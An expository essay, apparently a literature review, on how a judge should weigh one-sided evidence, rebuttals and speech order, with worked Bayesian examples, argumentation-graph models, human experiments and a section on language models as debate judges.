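Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman demonstrated it in 2011. In one question, they asked participants how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives in November 2010, and some participants also read that the Denver Post had endorsed a Republican in a close Colorado race (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). Although one endorsement can hardly hurt a party's chances,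 people who receive weak evidence of this kind can give the outcome a lower probability than people who receive none, according to Brown University (2011), where the three psychologists worked.

The psychologists regard this as an error and attribute it to people neglecting alternative causes (Medical Xpress, 2011). Someone who reads about the endorsement thinks about how little it could help the party and forgets the many other ways the party might win.

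A commenter in the forum discussion *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* objected that the participants may have been reasoning well, because a Bayesian should ask why somebody reported this evidence. If it was the best available, the Republicans' prospects were poor. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) supports this with a mathematical model in which researchers attempt random numbers of weak and strong experiments. In this model, weak evidence can lower a perfectly rational observer's belief even if the only bias is in which results people report.

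The election question can't settle the matter, because nobody told the participants who had picked the endorsement or why. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) uses a game in which the judge knows what each speaker wants. The judge has to say whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the average is longer than five inches, and the other if she decides that it is shorter.

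Suppose each of five sticks is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9, and the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick. If he picked it at random, the probability that the five sticks average more than five inches rises from 0.47 to 0.54. If he picked the longest, none of the other four is above six inches, and the probability falls to 0.03.

Barnett and colleagues' model also covers speakers between these extremes. A contestant shows a particular stick with probability proportional to L^β, where L is the credence that a judge who took the stick at face value would give to the contestant's side, and β measures how hard he tries to persuade. At β = 0 he picks at random. At β = 2 he is four times as likely to show a stick that would leave such a judge at 0.8 as one that would leave her at 0.4. As β grows, he becomes almost certain to show his best stick.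 The judge then applies Bayes' rule to his choice of stick as well as to the stick itself.

In the experiment, 723 people first predicted which stick from a sample set each contestant would show. They then acted as judges, reporting their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds expected contestants to show the strongest stick. When the first contestant showed these people a stick only an inch from the midpoint, their average belief in his side was 34.7, well below neutral. The other third averaged 50.1, so the weak stick had no effect on them.

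This is good evidence that expectations about the speaker matter, because neglect of alternative causes wouldn't explain why the two groups differed. However, the researchers measured people's expectations rather than assigning them, so the participants who expected weaker sticks may just have been less attentive in both parts. The experiment did include attention checks, and many of these participants gave sensible reasons, such as that a contestant might hold back his strongest stick to look neutral. Even the suspicious judges stopped far short of the 0.03 calculated above. The best fit for β was 2.26, which describes a contestant who prefers strong sticks but often shows others.

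### Hearing a weak reply

*When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments on how people's confidence changed after they heard two sides of a dispute. Hearing a weak case for the second side could make them more confident in the first.

They explain this with a reference point. The judge has a minimum acceptable strength in mind, and a case that falls short of it counts against the side that made it. Barnett and colleagues write the rule as

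new credence = old credence + η × (s − R),

where s is the strength of the case, R is the minimum acceptable strength and η is how strongly she reacts. Suppose a juror gives innocence a credence of 0.30 after hearing the prosecution. She expects the defence to manage a strength of at least 0.5, and it manages 0.2. With η = 0.5, her credence in innocence falls by 0.15 and her credence in guilt rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

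The selection argument gives the same result. The judge at the start of this section reached a credence of 0.75 in the claim after hearing a strong argument for it. If the opponent has the same chances of finding arguments for his own side but offers only a weak one, her credence should rise to 0.93.

Barnett and colleagues fitted both models to the stick judgments, and the fits barely differed. On a measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better, their best model scored −16.4 and the reference-point model −13.3, each with a standard error above 9. The two models may also be compatible, since a judge could set R according to what she expects of the speaker. In that case, she should lower R when she learns that the defence lawyer took over the case that morning.

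Ulrike Hahn and colleagues found that the effect of faint praise also depends on its source. A referee who writes only that James is punctual and polite has probably damaged James's chances. To model this, the researchers add to Bayes' theorem a condition called epistemic closure, which roughly means that the speaker would have known about any better evidence and mentioned it. A professor who taught James for three years plausibly meets this condition, but a neighbour probably doesn't. The model has no adjustable parameters and fitted experimental data well.

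Judges don't always discount one-sided arguments enough. In an experiment reported in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, by Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, some participants read the arguments for both sides of a legal dispute and acted as jurors. Others read only one side and predicted how many of these jurors would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read, although they could see that half the case was missing. They were also more confident than people who had read both sides, and generally less accurate.

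The two findings are compatible because people in the stick game noticed that the speaker in front of them had done badly, whereas people in the legal cases had to imagine what someone else would have said. A judge in consultancy has to imagine this too, since she hears an adviser and no opponent. The bias shrank greatly when Brenner and colleagues asked people to rate how strong the other side's case was, and that question would be easy to add to a consultancy experiment.

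### When the speaker may be wrong or lying

In the stick game nobody could lie. If a speaker may say false things, the judge needs a credence in his reliability as well as in the claim, and each speech may change both. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann give a simple model of this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A reliable speaker asserts the claim only if it is true. An unreliable speaker asserts it with a fixed probability a, whether or not it is true.

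Suppose a judge gives a claim a 0.2 probability of being true and the speaker a 0.5 probability of being reliable. She also assumes that an unreliable speaker would assert the claim with probability a = 0.5, whether or not it is true. The probability that the speaker asserts the claim is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if it is true and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is false. When he asserts it, her credence in the claim rises from 0.20 to 0.43, and her credence in his reliability falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Most people would react this way to a surprising story from a stranger.

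For a partisan, a is closer to 1, because an unreliable partisan will assert anything that helps his side. Suppose a is 1 and the judge initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5. Hearing the claim raises that probability only to 0.67. It also lowers the judge's estimate of the speaker's reliability to 0.33, even though the claim was plausible, because a reliable speaker would have made it half the time and an unreliable one always would.

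The same model shows how one exposed falsehood affects the judge's belief in what the speaker said earlier. Suppose he makes two unrelated factual claims. The judge starts with a credence of 0.5 in each and gives him an even chance of being reliable. This time, a reliable speaker's claims are right 95% of the time and an unreliable speaker's are right half the time. After hearing both claims, she gives each a credence of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.725. The opponent then proves that the second claim is false. An unreliable speaker is ten times as likely as a reliable one to make a false claim, so her credence in his reliability drops from 0.50 to 0.09. Although no one has challenged the first claim, her credence in it falls from 0.725 to 0.54.

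To make this correction, the judge has to remember which of her beliefs depend on what that speaker said. She also has to decide what kind of mistake he made. If honest speakers get dates wrong about as often as dishonest ones, a wrong date should lower her trust in him very little, but an opponent has a strong incentive to present it as proof of bad character. The model also treats reliability as a single trait, though a speaker who is careless about the law may be careful with figures.

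A more serious limit is that a speaker can mislead without saying anything false, as happened in the second speech of the Reno debate. Checking for lies doesn't help against such a speaker, so the judge has to reason about what the speaker left out.

### What silence shows when facts can be proved

Economists who study persuasion often assume that a speaker can prove what he knows or keep quiet, but cannot fake proof. In the simplest version, the judge then learns everything through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose the quality of a speaker's case is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. If the judge treated silence as average, she would put silent speakers at 5.5, so everyone with a 6 or better would speak up. Silence would then mean a quality of 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so speakers with a 4 or 5 would speak up as well. That would leave 1 to 3, with an average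 of 2, so the 3s would speak up. The 2s would follow, leaving only the 1s silent.

The judge discounts a one-sided speaker by assuming the worst about anything the speaker leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude that if she is sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the speaker's interests, she may not need a second speaker. If she is naive or poorly informed, adding competing speakers is not generally enough, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. In a two-sided debate, any fact that hurts one speaker helps the other, so each will bring out what the other withholds, and the judge doesn't need to be suspicious of either.

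On this account, debate looks most useful when the judge is naive and the speakers are well informed. That is encouraging for people who want to use debate to supervise AI systems, but the argument also assumes that both speakers know every important fact, can prove it and have time to present it.

A speaker may be silent about a fact because he never knew it. In the earlier example, a strong argument exists with probability 0.9 or 0.3. If the speaker finds it only half the time when it exists, hearing it still raises the judge's belief from 0.50 to 0.75, because the likelihood ratio is still 3 (0.45/0.15). Not hearing it lowers her belief only to 0.39, rather than to 0.125 as before. If she can't tell ignorance from concealment, unravelling stops, because a speaker with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of Alberto Gonzales,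 a former US attorney general, whose listeners could not be sure how much he knew.

In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studies an arbitrator who must set the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff. Each party can prove the facts it presents but not how much it knows. In one equilibrium, both parties present only the facts that help them, and the arbitrator adjusts her decision according to how well informed each party is likely to be.

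Suppose a fact is equally likely to favour the plaintiff or the defendant, and each would mention it only if it helped their own case. The plaintiff would know of it with probability 0.8 and the defendant with probability 0.2. If neither mentions it, the arbitrator should consider that the chance of this silence is 0.2 if the fact favours the plaintiff and 0.8 if it favours the defendant. The arbitrator should therefore put only 0.2 on the fact favouring the plaintiff, which in effect places the burden of proof on the party with better access to the facts.

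*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares this arbitrator with one who investigates the case herself. Even if the investigator is on average as well informed as the opposing parties, hearing the parties is strictly better, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof where it draws out the most information. A judge who wants this advantage has to know which side has better access to information. She can reasonably assume equal access in a debate between two copies of one language model, but she shouldn't assume it between a company and a former customer.

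A speaker's silence about an opponent's argument is informative in the same way, as long as the speaker had the knowledge and time to answer it. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible if the opponent doesn't refute it, and some debating competitions make this a convention.

### Choosing which replies to accept

If the judge has time for only a few arguments, even well-informed opponents cannot tell her everything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask how she should judge a short debate to be wrong as rarely as possible. They began with a puzzle about what people find persuasive. Students imagined a debate in which their opponent had shown that education had got worse in Bangkok. They could reply that it had improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels, but had time for only one city. Half of 38 students chose Manila. When the opponent's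 city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels.

The question was about capitals all over the world, so a nearby city is no better as evidence than a distant one. In another version, 58 students had to answer an expert's report about Tuesday's television programmes with a report about either Wednesday's or Thursday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday's. Glazer and Rubinstein call their experimental evidence preliminary but argue that the intuition behind these choices need not be a fallacy.

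In one model, each of five aspects of a question favours one of two debaters, A or B, and the debater favoured by at least three should win. This gives 32 possible states, all counted equally. Both debaters know the state. Each can prove that an aspect favours them, but neither can lie. The judge has time for only two arguments in total.

Suppose A makes an argument and B replies with one of his own. The judge is wrong in 15 states if she accepts any reply, because A then loses whenever B has anything to say. She is also wrong in 15 states if she accepts no reply, because A then wins whenever he has at least one argument. She does much better by deciding in advance which replies answer which arguments. Under the best rule, B can answer aspect 1 only with 2, aspect 2 with 3 or 5, aspect 3 with 4, aspect 4 with 2 or 5, and aspect 5 with 1 or 4.

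If A proves that aspect 1 favours him and B answers with aspect 3, B loses. B would have used aspect 2 if he could, so the judge infers that it favours A. A then has two aspects and B has one, so A has the majority unless both remaining aspects favour B. The probability that A is right is 3/4. If B answers with aspect 2 instead, the probability is only 1/5. The two replies are equally good evidence on their own, but the judge infers different things from them about what B was unable to say.

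The judge still decides wrongly in three states. She decides for A when he has only aspects 1 and 2 or only 3 and 4, and for B when A has 1, 3 and 5. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for two arguments of this kind does better.

| Form of debate | How the judge decides | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, two arguments | Any two arguments win | 10 |
| One speaker, two arguments | Both must come from aspects 1–3, or both from 4–5 | 4 |
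| Simultaneous, one argument each | Best possible rule | 5 |
| Sequential, one argument each | Best possible rule | 3 |
| Sequential, one argument each | The reply must come from the same group, 1–3 or 4–5 | 7 |

Having two speakers is not an advantage in itself. The best simultaneous debate produces more errors than the best one-speaker rule, and so does a sequential debate with an easily stated rule, such as "answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city". The rule with three errors depends on an arbitrary list of numbered replies, and Glazer and Rubinstein accept that nobody uses such lists. Real judges are limited to rules they can put into ordinary language.

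Glazer and Rubinstein describe an equilibrium in which the debaters expect the judge to use the list, and following it is then her best response to what they say. She therefore doesn't have to commit to the list before the debate or follow it against her better judgment.

The count also depends on the ban on assertions without proof. Suppose that A may name three aspects that he says favour him, and B wins if he can prove that one of them doesn't. The judge then makes no mistakes and has to check at most one fact. Irving and colleagues hope for something similar when they claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This rule works here because B knows every aspect and can prove any of them. If B knew only some of the aspects, A could sometimes give a false list that B couldn't refute.

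### When there is time for every relevant fact

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, ask a related question about longer debates. They model the world as an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is also a number between 0 and 1 and depends on some of the features. Two debaters who know everything each propose an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time. After N rounds, the judge has seen 2N features and makes her best estimate of the answer. The debater whose proposal is closer to her estimate wins.

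If the question depends on no more than N features, each debater's best strategy is to propose the true answer. Either debater can reveal every relevant feature in his own N turns, whatever the other does, and the judge must then arrive at the truth. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the judge starts with accurate probabilities for every combination of features and never makes an error in updating them. Kovařík and Carey also leave out lying, because the opponent can point to a lie and the judge can check one feature herself. In a debate about immigration policy, by contrast, the speakers may disagree about what the features are.

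With fewer rounds, the error can be large. Suppose the claim is that an odd number of ten tossed coins landed heads, and the debate has nine rounds. The debater for the true side can reveal nine coins, while his opponent talks only about irrelevant things, such as the weather. Nine coins give no evidence about whether the total number of heads is odd or even, so the judge ends at 0.5, where she began.

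She ends there because Kovařík and Carey's judge updates only on the features she sees and never asks why a debater chose them. A more suspicious judge would notice that one debater kept turning over coins while the other turned over none. If the second debater had turned over even one, the first could have shown the judge the other nine. Only the debater on the wrong side has a reason to prevent that, so the suspicious judge can tell who is right without seeing the tenth coin.

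## What a rebuttal does to an earlier argument

A speaker can answer an argument with evidence for the opposite conclusion, which the philosopher John Pollock called a rebutting defeater. The speaker can also give a reason to think that the argument doesn't support its conclusion, which Pollock called an undercutting defeater (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeasible Reasoning*). Suppose a wall looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. Someone who says he painted it white last week is offering a rebutting defeater. If he instead points to a red lamp above the wall, he is offering an undercutting defeater, because a white wall would also look red under that lamp.

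The difference matters to a judge who follows a debate by updating a single number. Suppose a speaker claims that a river is polluted and reports a positive reading from an analyser. One analyser in ten is broken, and a broken one always reads positive. Testing 100 polluted rivers and 100 clean ones would give the following results.

| | Broken, reads positive | Working, reads positive | Working, reads negative |
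|---|---|---|---|
| 100 polluted rivers | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| 100 clean rivers | 10 | 10 | 80 |

In a sample with equal numbers of polluted and clean rivers, 80 polluted rivers and 20 clean ones give a positive reading. A positive reading therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, and it raises an undecided judge's probability that a river is polluted from 0.50 to 0.80. The opponent could rebut the reading with a negative result from an independent laboratory. If that result has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the judge returns to 0.50. The opponent could instead undercut the reading by showing that the analyser was broken. Only ten polluted rivers and ten clean ones have a positive reading from a broken analyser, so the judge again returns to 0.50.

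A broken analyser is not evidence about the river, because faults are equally common in both groups. If the judge had heard about the fault first, she would have stayed at 0.50, and the reading would not have changed her belief either. The news of the fault has a likelihood ratio of 1 on its own. After a positive reading, its ratio is (10/80)/(10/20), or 1/4, which cancels the reading's ratio of 4.

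A judge who remembers only her credence can't tell how far to lower it when a rebuttal undercuts an earlier argument. Suppose her credence has risen from 0.50 to 0.80. If the undercut argument produced the whole rise, she should go back to 0.50. If it was one of two independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, she should fall only to 0.67. A running credence was enough in the earlier calculations only because the arguments were independent, whereas an undercutter depends on the argument it attacks.

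The judge also needs to remember how the opponent replied. Suppose the first speaker now proves that the analyser was working. If the opponent had said it was broken, the judge is left with 70 polluted rivers and 10 clean ones, and her probability that the river is polluted should rise from 0.50 to 0.88. That is higher than the original 0.80 because she had already allowed for some chance of a fault. If the opponent had instead cited the other laboratory's result, the same proof should raise her probability only from 0.50 to 0.64.

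Usually the proof will be weaker than this, leaving her unsure whether there was a fault. Before anyone mentioned a fault, she should have put its probability at 0.2, since 20 of the 100 positive readings come from broken analysers. The argument regains its full strength only if the first speaker's answer brings that probability back down to 0.2. If she still thinks a fault is as likely as not, Jeffrey's rule gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.875, or 0.69, for the first speaker's claim.

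### Keeping every argument on a graph

Computer scientists avoid the problem by keeping all the arguments. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a debate as a graph, in which each argument is a point with an arrow to every argument it attacks. The graph leaves out what the arguments say and how strong they are. A judge accepts an argument if she rejects all its attackers, and rejects it if she accepts at least one of them.

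Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, give this example:

- A: Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill.
- B: Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone usage.
- C: Mary is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder.

After hearing A alone, the judge accepts it. B then attacks A, and since nothing attacks B, she accepts B and rejects A. When C attacks B, she accepts C and rejects B. A now has no accepted attacker, so she accepts it again, which is called reinstatement. Pollock's theory has a similar rule for each step of an argument. As Koons (2021) states it in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, a step stands if the steps it rests on stand and everything that defeats it is itself defeated.

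The graph lets the judge go back and cancel an argument, but it doesn't give her a credence in the claim. If she rejects the argument from the river analyser, she loses a reason to think the river is polluted without gaining a reason to think it is clean. The graph doesn't contain a credence of 0.50 for her to return to.

Dung's conditions can also leave the answer open when arguments attack each other. Suppose A is that Cody does not fly and so can't escape by flying, and B, which attacks A, is that Cody is a bird and so flies. B is attacked by C, that Cody is a rabbit, and by D, that he is a cat. C and D also attack each other, since Cody can't be both. The judge can accept C and reject D, or the reverse. Under grounded semantics, the most cautious version of the theory, the judge accepts none of the four arguments. Under preferred semantics, the judge considers both options and accepts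 A because it survives in each. A Bayesian who was sure that Cody was a rabbit or a cat would also accept A, because Cody isn't a bird in either case.

### Giving the arguments strengths

In a simple chain of replies, each unanswered attack reverses the judge's verdict on A, even if the attack is weak. Gradual semantics replace acceptance and rejection with a strength between 0 and 1. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) names DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016, as one of the most popular gradual semantics.

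Each argument starts with a base score τ, its strength before anyone replies. The rule first combines the strengths x₁, x₂, … of its attackers into one number,

v⁻ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…,

and combines its supporters into v⁺ in the same way. An argument with no attackers has v⁻ = 0, and one with no supporters has v⁺ = 0. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives the final strength as

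- τ × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)) if the attackers are stronger,
- τ + (1 − τ) × (v⁺ − v⁻) if the supporters are stronger,
- τ if they are equal.

Arguments A, B and C each have a base score of 0.5, which is also A's strength when nothing attacks it. When B attacks A, A falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. When C then attacks B, B falls to 0.25 and A rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, recovering half of what it lost. If the replies continued indefinitely, A would rise and fall by smaller amounts each time and converge to 1/3.

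*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) points out that under DF-QuAD, an attacker with a score near 1 drives its target almost to 0, whatever the target's base score. For example, an attacker at 0.95 reduces a target with a base score of 0.99 to about 0.05. In Bayes' rule, a strong argument on one side doesn't erase a strong argument on the other, because their likelihood ratios multiply. DF-QuAD also doesn't distinguish rebutting from undercutting, and its base scores are not probabilities that anyone could check against outcomes.

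### Probabilities for what the listener believes and notices

Anthony Hunter and his colleagues attach probabilities to Dung's graphs to describe real listeners. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2017) reviews two such approaches.

In the epistemic approach, the probability of an argument is how strongly the listener believes it, and the graph of attacks between arguments restricts which beliefs are consistent. One condition is that her belief in an argument should be at most one minus her belief in any attacker. Another is that it should be at least one minus the sum of her beliefs in its attackers. If an argument has only one attacker, the two conditions together require her belief in it to equal one minus her belief in the attacker. For example, if B is the only attacker of A, a listener who believes B at 0.7 must believe A at 0.3. If she then hears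 C, the only attacker of B, and believes it at 0.9, she must lower B to 0.1 and raise A to 0.9. Applying the conditions after every turn gives a sequence of beliefs, but they don't take into account how strongly she believed A before the dialogue began.

The constellation approach assigns a probability to each possible argument graph, because listeners may notice different attacks. Suppose a listener notices each attack with probability 0.8, independently of the others. After B speaks, she still accepts A if she missed B's attack on A, which has probability 0.2. After C speaks, she rejects A only if she noticed B's attack on A and missed C's attack on B, so she accepts A with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84.

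| Latest speech | Dung's graph | DF-QuAD strength of A | Chance that this listener accepts A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B attacks A | Rejected | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C attacks B | Accepted | 0.375 | 0.84 |
| D attacks C | Rejected | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The last column shows that a group's average could recover only partly even if each listener followed Dung's rule perfectly.

### How far people let an argument recover

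Rahwan and colleagues tested reinstatement on 20 people they approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person worked through six sets of arguments like those about Mary's phone bill. They saw A alone, then A with B, then A with B and C, and each time rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after B and 5.2 after C, so C restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points that B had removed.

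The researchers suggest that seeing one objection, even a refuted one, may have prompted people to consider others. A simpler explanation is that C left people unsure about B's conclusion, so they still had good reason to doubt A. When the researchers checked their materials by asking 18 other people to rate B's conclusion with and without C, C lowered the rating only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. The river example gives the same result when the judge is left unsure about the fault.

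In a further study with 47 people, some saw examples like Cody's, in which two conflicting arguments both attack B. A's conclusion recovered about as well as it did when only one argument attacked B, and the recovery did not detectably depend on whether people thought one of the two arguments was better. Under grounded semantics A would stay rejected, so this result counts against grounded semantics as a description of how people reason.

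*New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen) repeated the test online with three groups of 130 people, about a fifth of whom didn't finish. In the group that saw the arguments one at a time, A's average rating was 5.61 when it appeared alone and 5.21 after C. Another group saw all three arguments at once and gave A an average rating of 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. The incomplete recovery therefore doesn't seem to come from people being surprised by an objection after they had committed to a rating.

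The third group first read general rules that covered the objections they would later see, such as the rule that a car will halt if its battery isn't working. If recovery is incomplete because one objection makes people think of others, this warning should have lowered their first rating and raised their last. Both ratings were higher than in the group without the warning, and the drop from first to last was about the same size.

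Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that participants may have had a different graph in mind, one in which the two arguments attack each other. If A assumes that a battery is dead and B concludes that it works, each contradicts the other, and someone who sees both attacks may be unable to decide between the arguments. The researchers also note that A always came first, so the order may have affected the results.

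Undercutting a reply doesn't always bring people back to the original speaker. Polberg and Hunter describe an experiment by Cerutti and colleagues that used four topics. In one, a politician says that independence would make a region's citizens poorer, and a financial expert produces a document showing otherwise. In the short versions, most people sided with the second speaker. Other people read longer versions, in which, for example, the moderator mentions newer research that disputes the document. Most of them said they couldn't tell who was right. If undercutting the reply had simply restored the original argument, they would have sided with the first speaker. But the politician had given no evidence, so once the document was in doubt, a judge had little reason to favour either side.

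### When people don't move at all

The dialogues in these experiments were short and mostly about things on which nobody had strong views. Polberg and Hunter instead used flu vaccination. They wrote two five-step dialogues and collected 40 sets of responses to each, from 69 people in all. At every step, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-level scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and said which statements were reasons for or against which others.

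In one dialogue, the first speaker claims that hospital staff don't need flu shots, and the second replies that staff are exposed to the virus a lot. The first says that a mask is enough, and the second replies that the virus also spreads by touch. The first then says that the vaccine causes flu, and the second replies that it only has side effects that people mistake for flu. Of the participants, 75% disagreed with the opening claim at every step, and another 17.5% agreed with it at every step. Nobody changed sides on the first reply. On average, opinions about a statement changed by less than one level on the scale.

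Participants saw the opening claim and the first reply together, so the experiment couldn't measure what they thought of the claim before it was attacked. The later exchanges had little effect. Many participants relied on what they already believed, including the false belief that flu shots cause flu.

Two participants changed sides on the opening claim, both when the mask argument appeared. One found the argument convincing, switched from disagreeing with the claim to agreeing, and didn't switch back when the opposing speaker answered it. The second participant rejected the argument, which was meant to support the claim, and then switched from agreeing to disagreeing.

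Participants also disagreed about which statements attacked which. No more than half of them identified all the attacks that the researchers had intended at any step of this dialogue, and only 30% did at the last step. In the other dialogue, about a vaccine for children, the final speaker says that a mercury-based preservative was removed over 15 years ago. Some people read this as an admission that the ingredients had been harmful, so for them it strengthened the objection to the vaccine that the speaker had meant to undercut.

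Most participants in the hospital dialogue used at least four of the seven levels, more than the three available in a model where arguments are only accepted, rejected or undecided. People satisfied the epistemic condition that sets a lower limit on belief in an attacked argument up to twice as often as the one that sets an upper limit, so they often went on believing an argument more strongly than the upper limit allowed, given their belief in its attackers.

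### Language models and argument graphs

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models assess arguments as a graph semantics would. The test used the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 short debates from the website DebatePedia. The models read each debate as a numbered list of arguments, without being told which supported or attacked which, and ranked them from strongest to weakest. The researchers compared these rankings with those of QuAD, an earlier relative of DF-QuAD. QuAD had access to the graph and gave every argument a starting strength of 0.5.

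The results are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With plain instructions, four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) averaged 0.11 on both sets of debates. With three worked examples that included step-by-step reasoning, the averages rose to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. The models did worse on longer debates. With the same worked examples, the correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, but 0.28 and 0.33 for the acts with 33 and 39.

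The models' agreement with QuAD also varied with the length and position of individual arguments. With plain instructions, the correlation on DebatePedia was 0.42 among the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 among the third quarter and 0.24 among the longest. It was 0.18, 0.31, −0.04 and 0.19 across the four quarters of the debate, from earliest to latest. Worked examples with reasoning almost removed the effect of length, but correlations by position still ranged from 0.41 for the earliest quarter to 0.72 for the second. Because these correlations measure only agreement with QuAD, they are not evidence that the models favoured earlier or later arguments.

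The researchers also shuffled the arguments for Llama 3 but kept the graph the same. With worked examples, the model's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently been using the order of the conversation to identify who was answering whom, as a human reader probably would.

A low correlation with QuAD does not necessarily mean that a model judged the arguments badly. Every argument started at 0.5, so QuAD gave a bare assertion the same initial weight as a published statistic, and a model that correctly gave the statistic more weight would have scored lower. QuAD also has an odd jump in its scores, which DF-QuAD removes. An argument at 0.5 with one attacker at 0.5 scores 0.25, but adding a supporter with zero strength raises it to 0.375, as much as a counterattack on the attacker would. The models tested date from 2024, except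 for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025 that did worse than the others on DebatePedia. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### The working rules of competitive debate

Many judges of competitive debates keep track of long chains of replies in real time by taking notes on a flow sheet. The sheet has a column for each speech, and the judge writes each reply beside the argument it answers. She can then read along a row to see whether an argument still stands after all the replies. If B answers A, C answers B, and nobody answers C, she crosses out B and restores A, as in Dung's graph.

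The flow sheet fixes the problem with the running credence, since the judge can find the argument that an undercutter attacks and remove only that one. It also helps her notice when a speaker repeats himself. However, it can tempt her to judge by the number of rows. A speaker who makes ten weak points gets ten rows, and his opponent needs time to answer them all. Five rows may rest on the same doubtful assumption and still look like five independent arguments. The sheet also records the debate as she understood it, and the vaccine experiment suggests that another careful listener would often have drawn different connections.

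Many judges, especially in American policy debate, treat an unanswered argument as conceded and accept it as true when deciding the debate. The rule discourages judges from answering arguments with their own opinions, as many people did in the vaccine experiment. It also makes sense because an opponent with a good answer would probably have given it.

Treating silence as proof can be a large error. Suppose a speaker argues that a small tax rise will lead to a war through five steps, and the judge gives each step a probability of 0.5 if the ones before it hold. The whole chain has a probability of about 0.03. If the opponent runs out of time before reaching it, a judge who treats silence as proof raises that to 1. In DF-QuAD, by contrast, an argument that nobody attacks keeps its base score. A judge could likewise leave an unanswered argument at the weight she first gave it, and raise it modestly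 if the opponent clearly had time to reply.

Debating competitions also commonly bar new arguments from the last speeches. Without this rule, a speaker could save his best attack for the end, when nobody can answer it. In Dung's graph, that attack would reverse the verdict even if it was poor. The rule limits the advantage of speaking last and gives the other side a chance to answer every argument the judge counts.

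A judge who follows a rule against new arguments in a speaker's last turn may have to ignore something true and decisive. In the Reno debate, the longitudes came up in the first speaker's last turn. A judge who counted them as a new argument would have disregarded them and finished at 0.3, on the wrong side. The rule would allow them if she instead counted them as a reply to the point about Nevada lying east of California. Most good late arguments answer something, so a judge who applies the rule has to decide how closely a reply must follow the argument it answers.

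## Why the order of speeches changes the verdict

A judge who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same credence whatever order she hears the evidence in. Many real judges don't, and the best-known description of their behavior is Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, in which the judge's current opinion serves as an anchor and she never revisits earlier evidence.

### The belief-adjustment model

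Let S be the judge's credence before a speech, and let s be the strength of the speech, from −1 (wholly against the claim) to +1 (wholly for it). Her new credence is

- S + β × (1 − S) × s if the speech favours the claim,
- S + α × S × s if it counts against the claim.

The numbers α and β, each between 0 and 1, are her sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable evidence respectively. A favourable speech moves her belief part of the way from S to 1, and an unfavourable one moves it part of the way from S to 0.

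A judge who starts at 0.50 with full sensitivity (α = β = 1) rises to 0.80 after a speech of strength +0.6. A speech of strength −0.6 then removes 60% of that, leaving her at 0.32. If she hears the speeches in the reverse order, she falls to 0.20 and then climbs 60% of the way to 1, reaching 0.68. In both cases she ends up siding with whoever spoke last, even though the speeches are equally strong.

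With full sensitivity and speeches of strength +a and −b, a judge with starting credence S ends at (1 − b) × [S + (1 − S)a] if the favourable speech comes first, and at a + (1 − a)(1 − b)S if it comes last. The difference between these is the size of the recency effect, a × b, which is 0.36 here. It doesn't depend on S, so the model predicts the same gap for a sceptic and a believer. Two opposing speeches of strength 0.2 produce a gap of only 0.04. Two speeches on the same side produce no gap. For example, speeches of +0.2 and +0.6 take her from 0.50 to 0.84 in either order.

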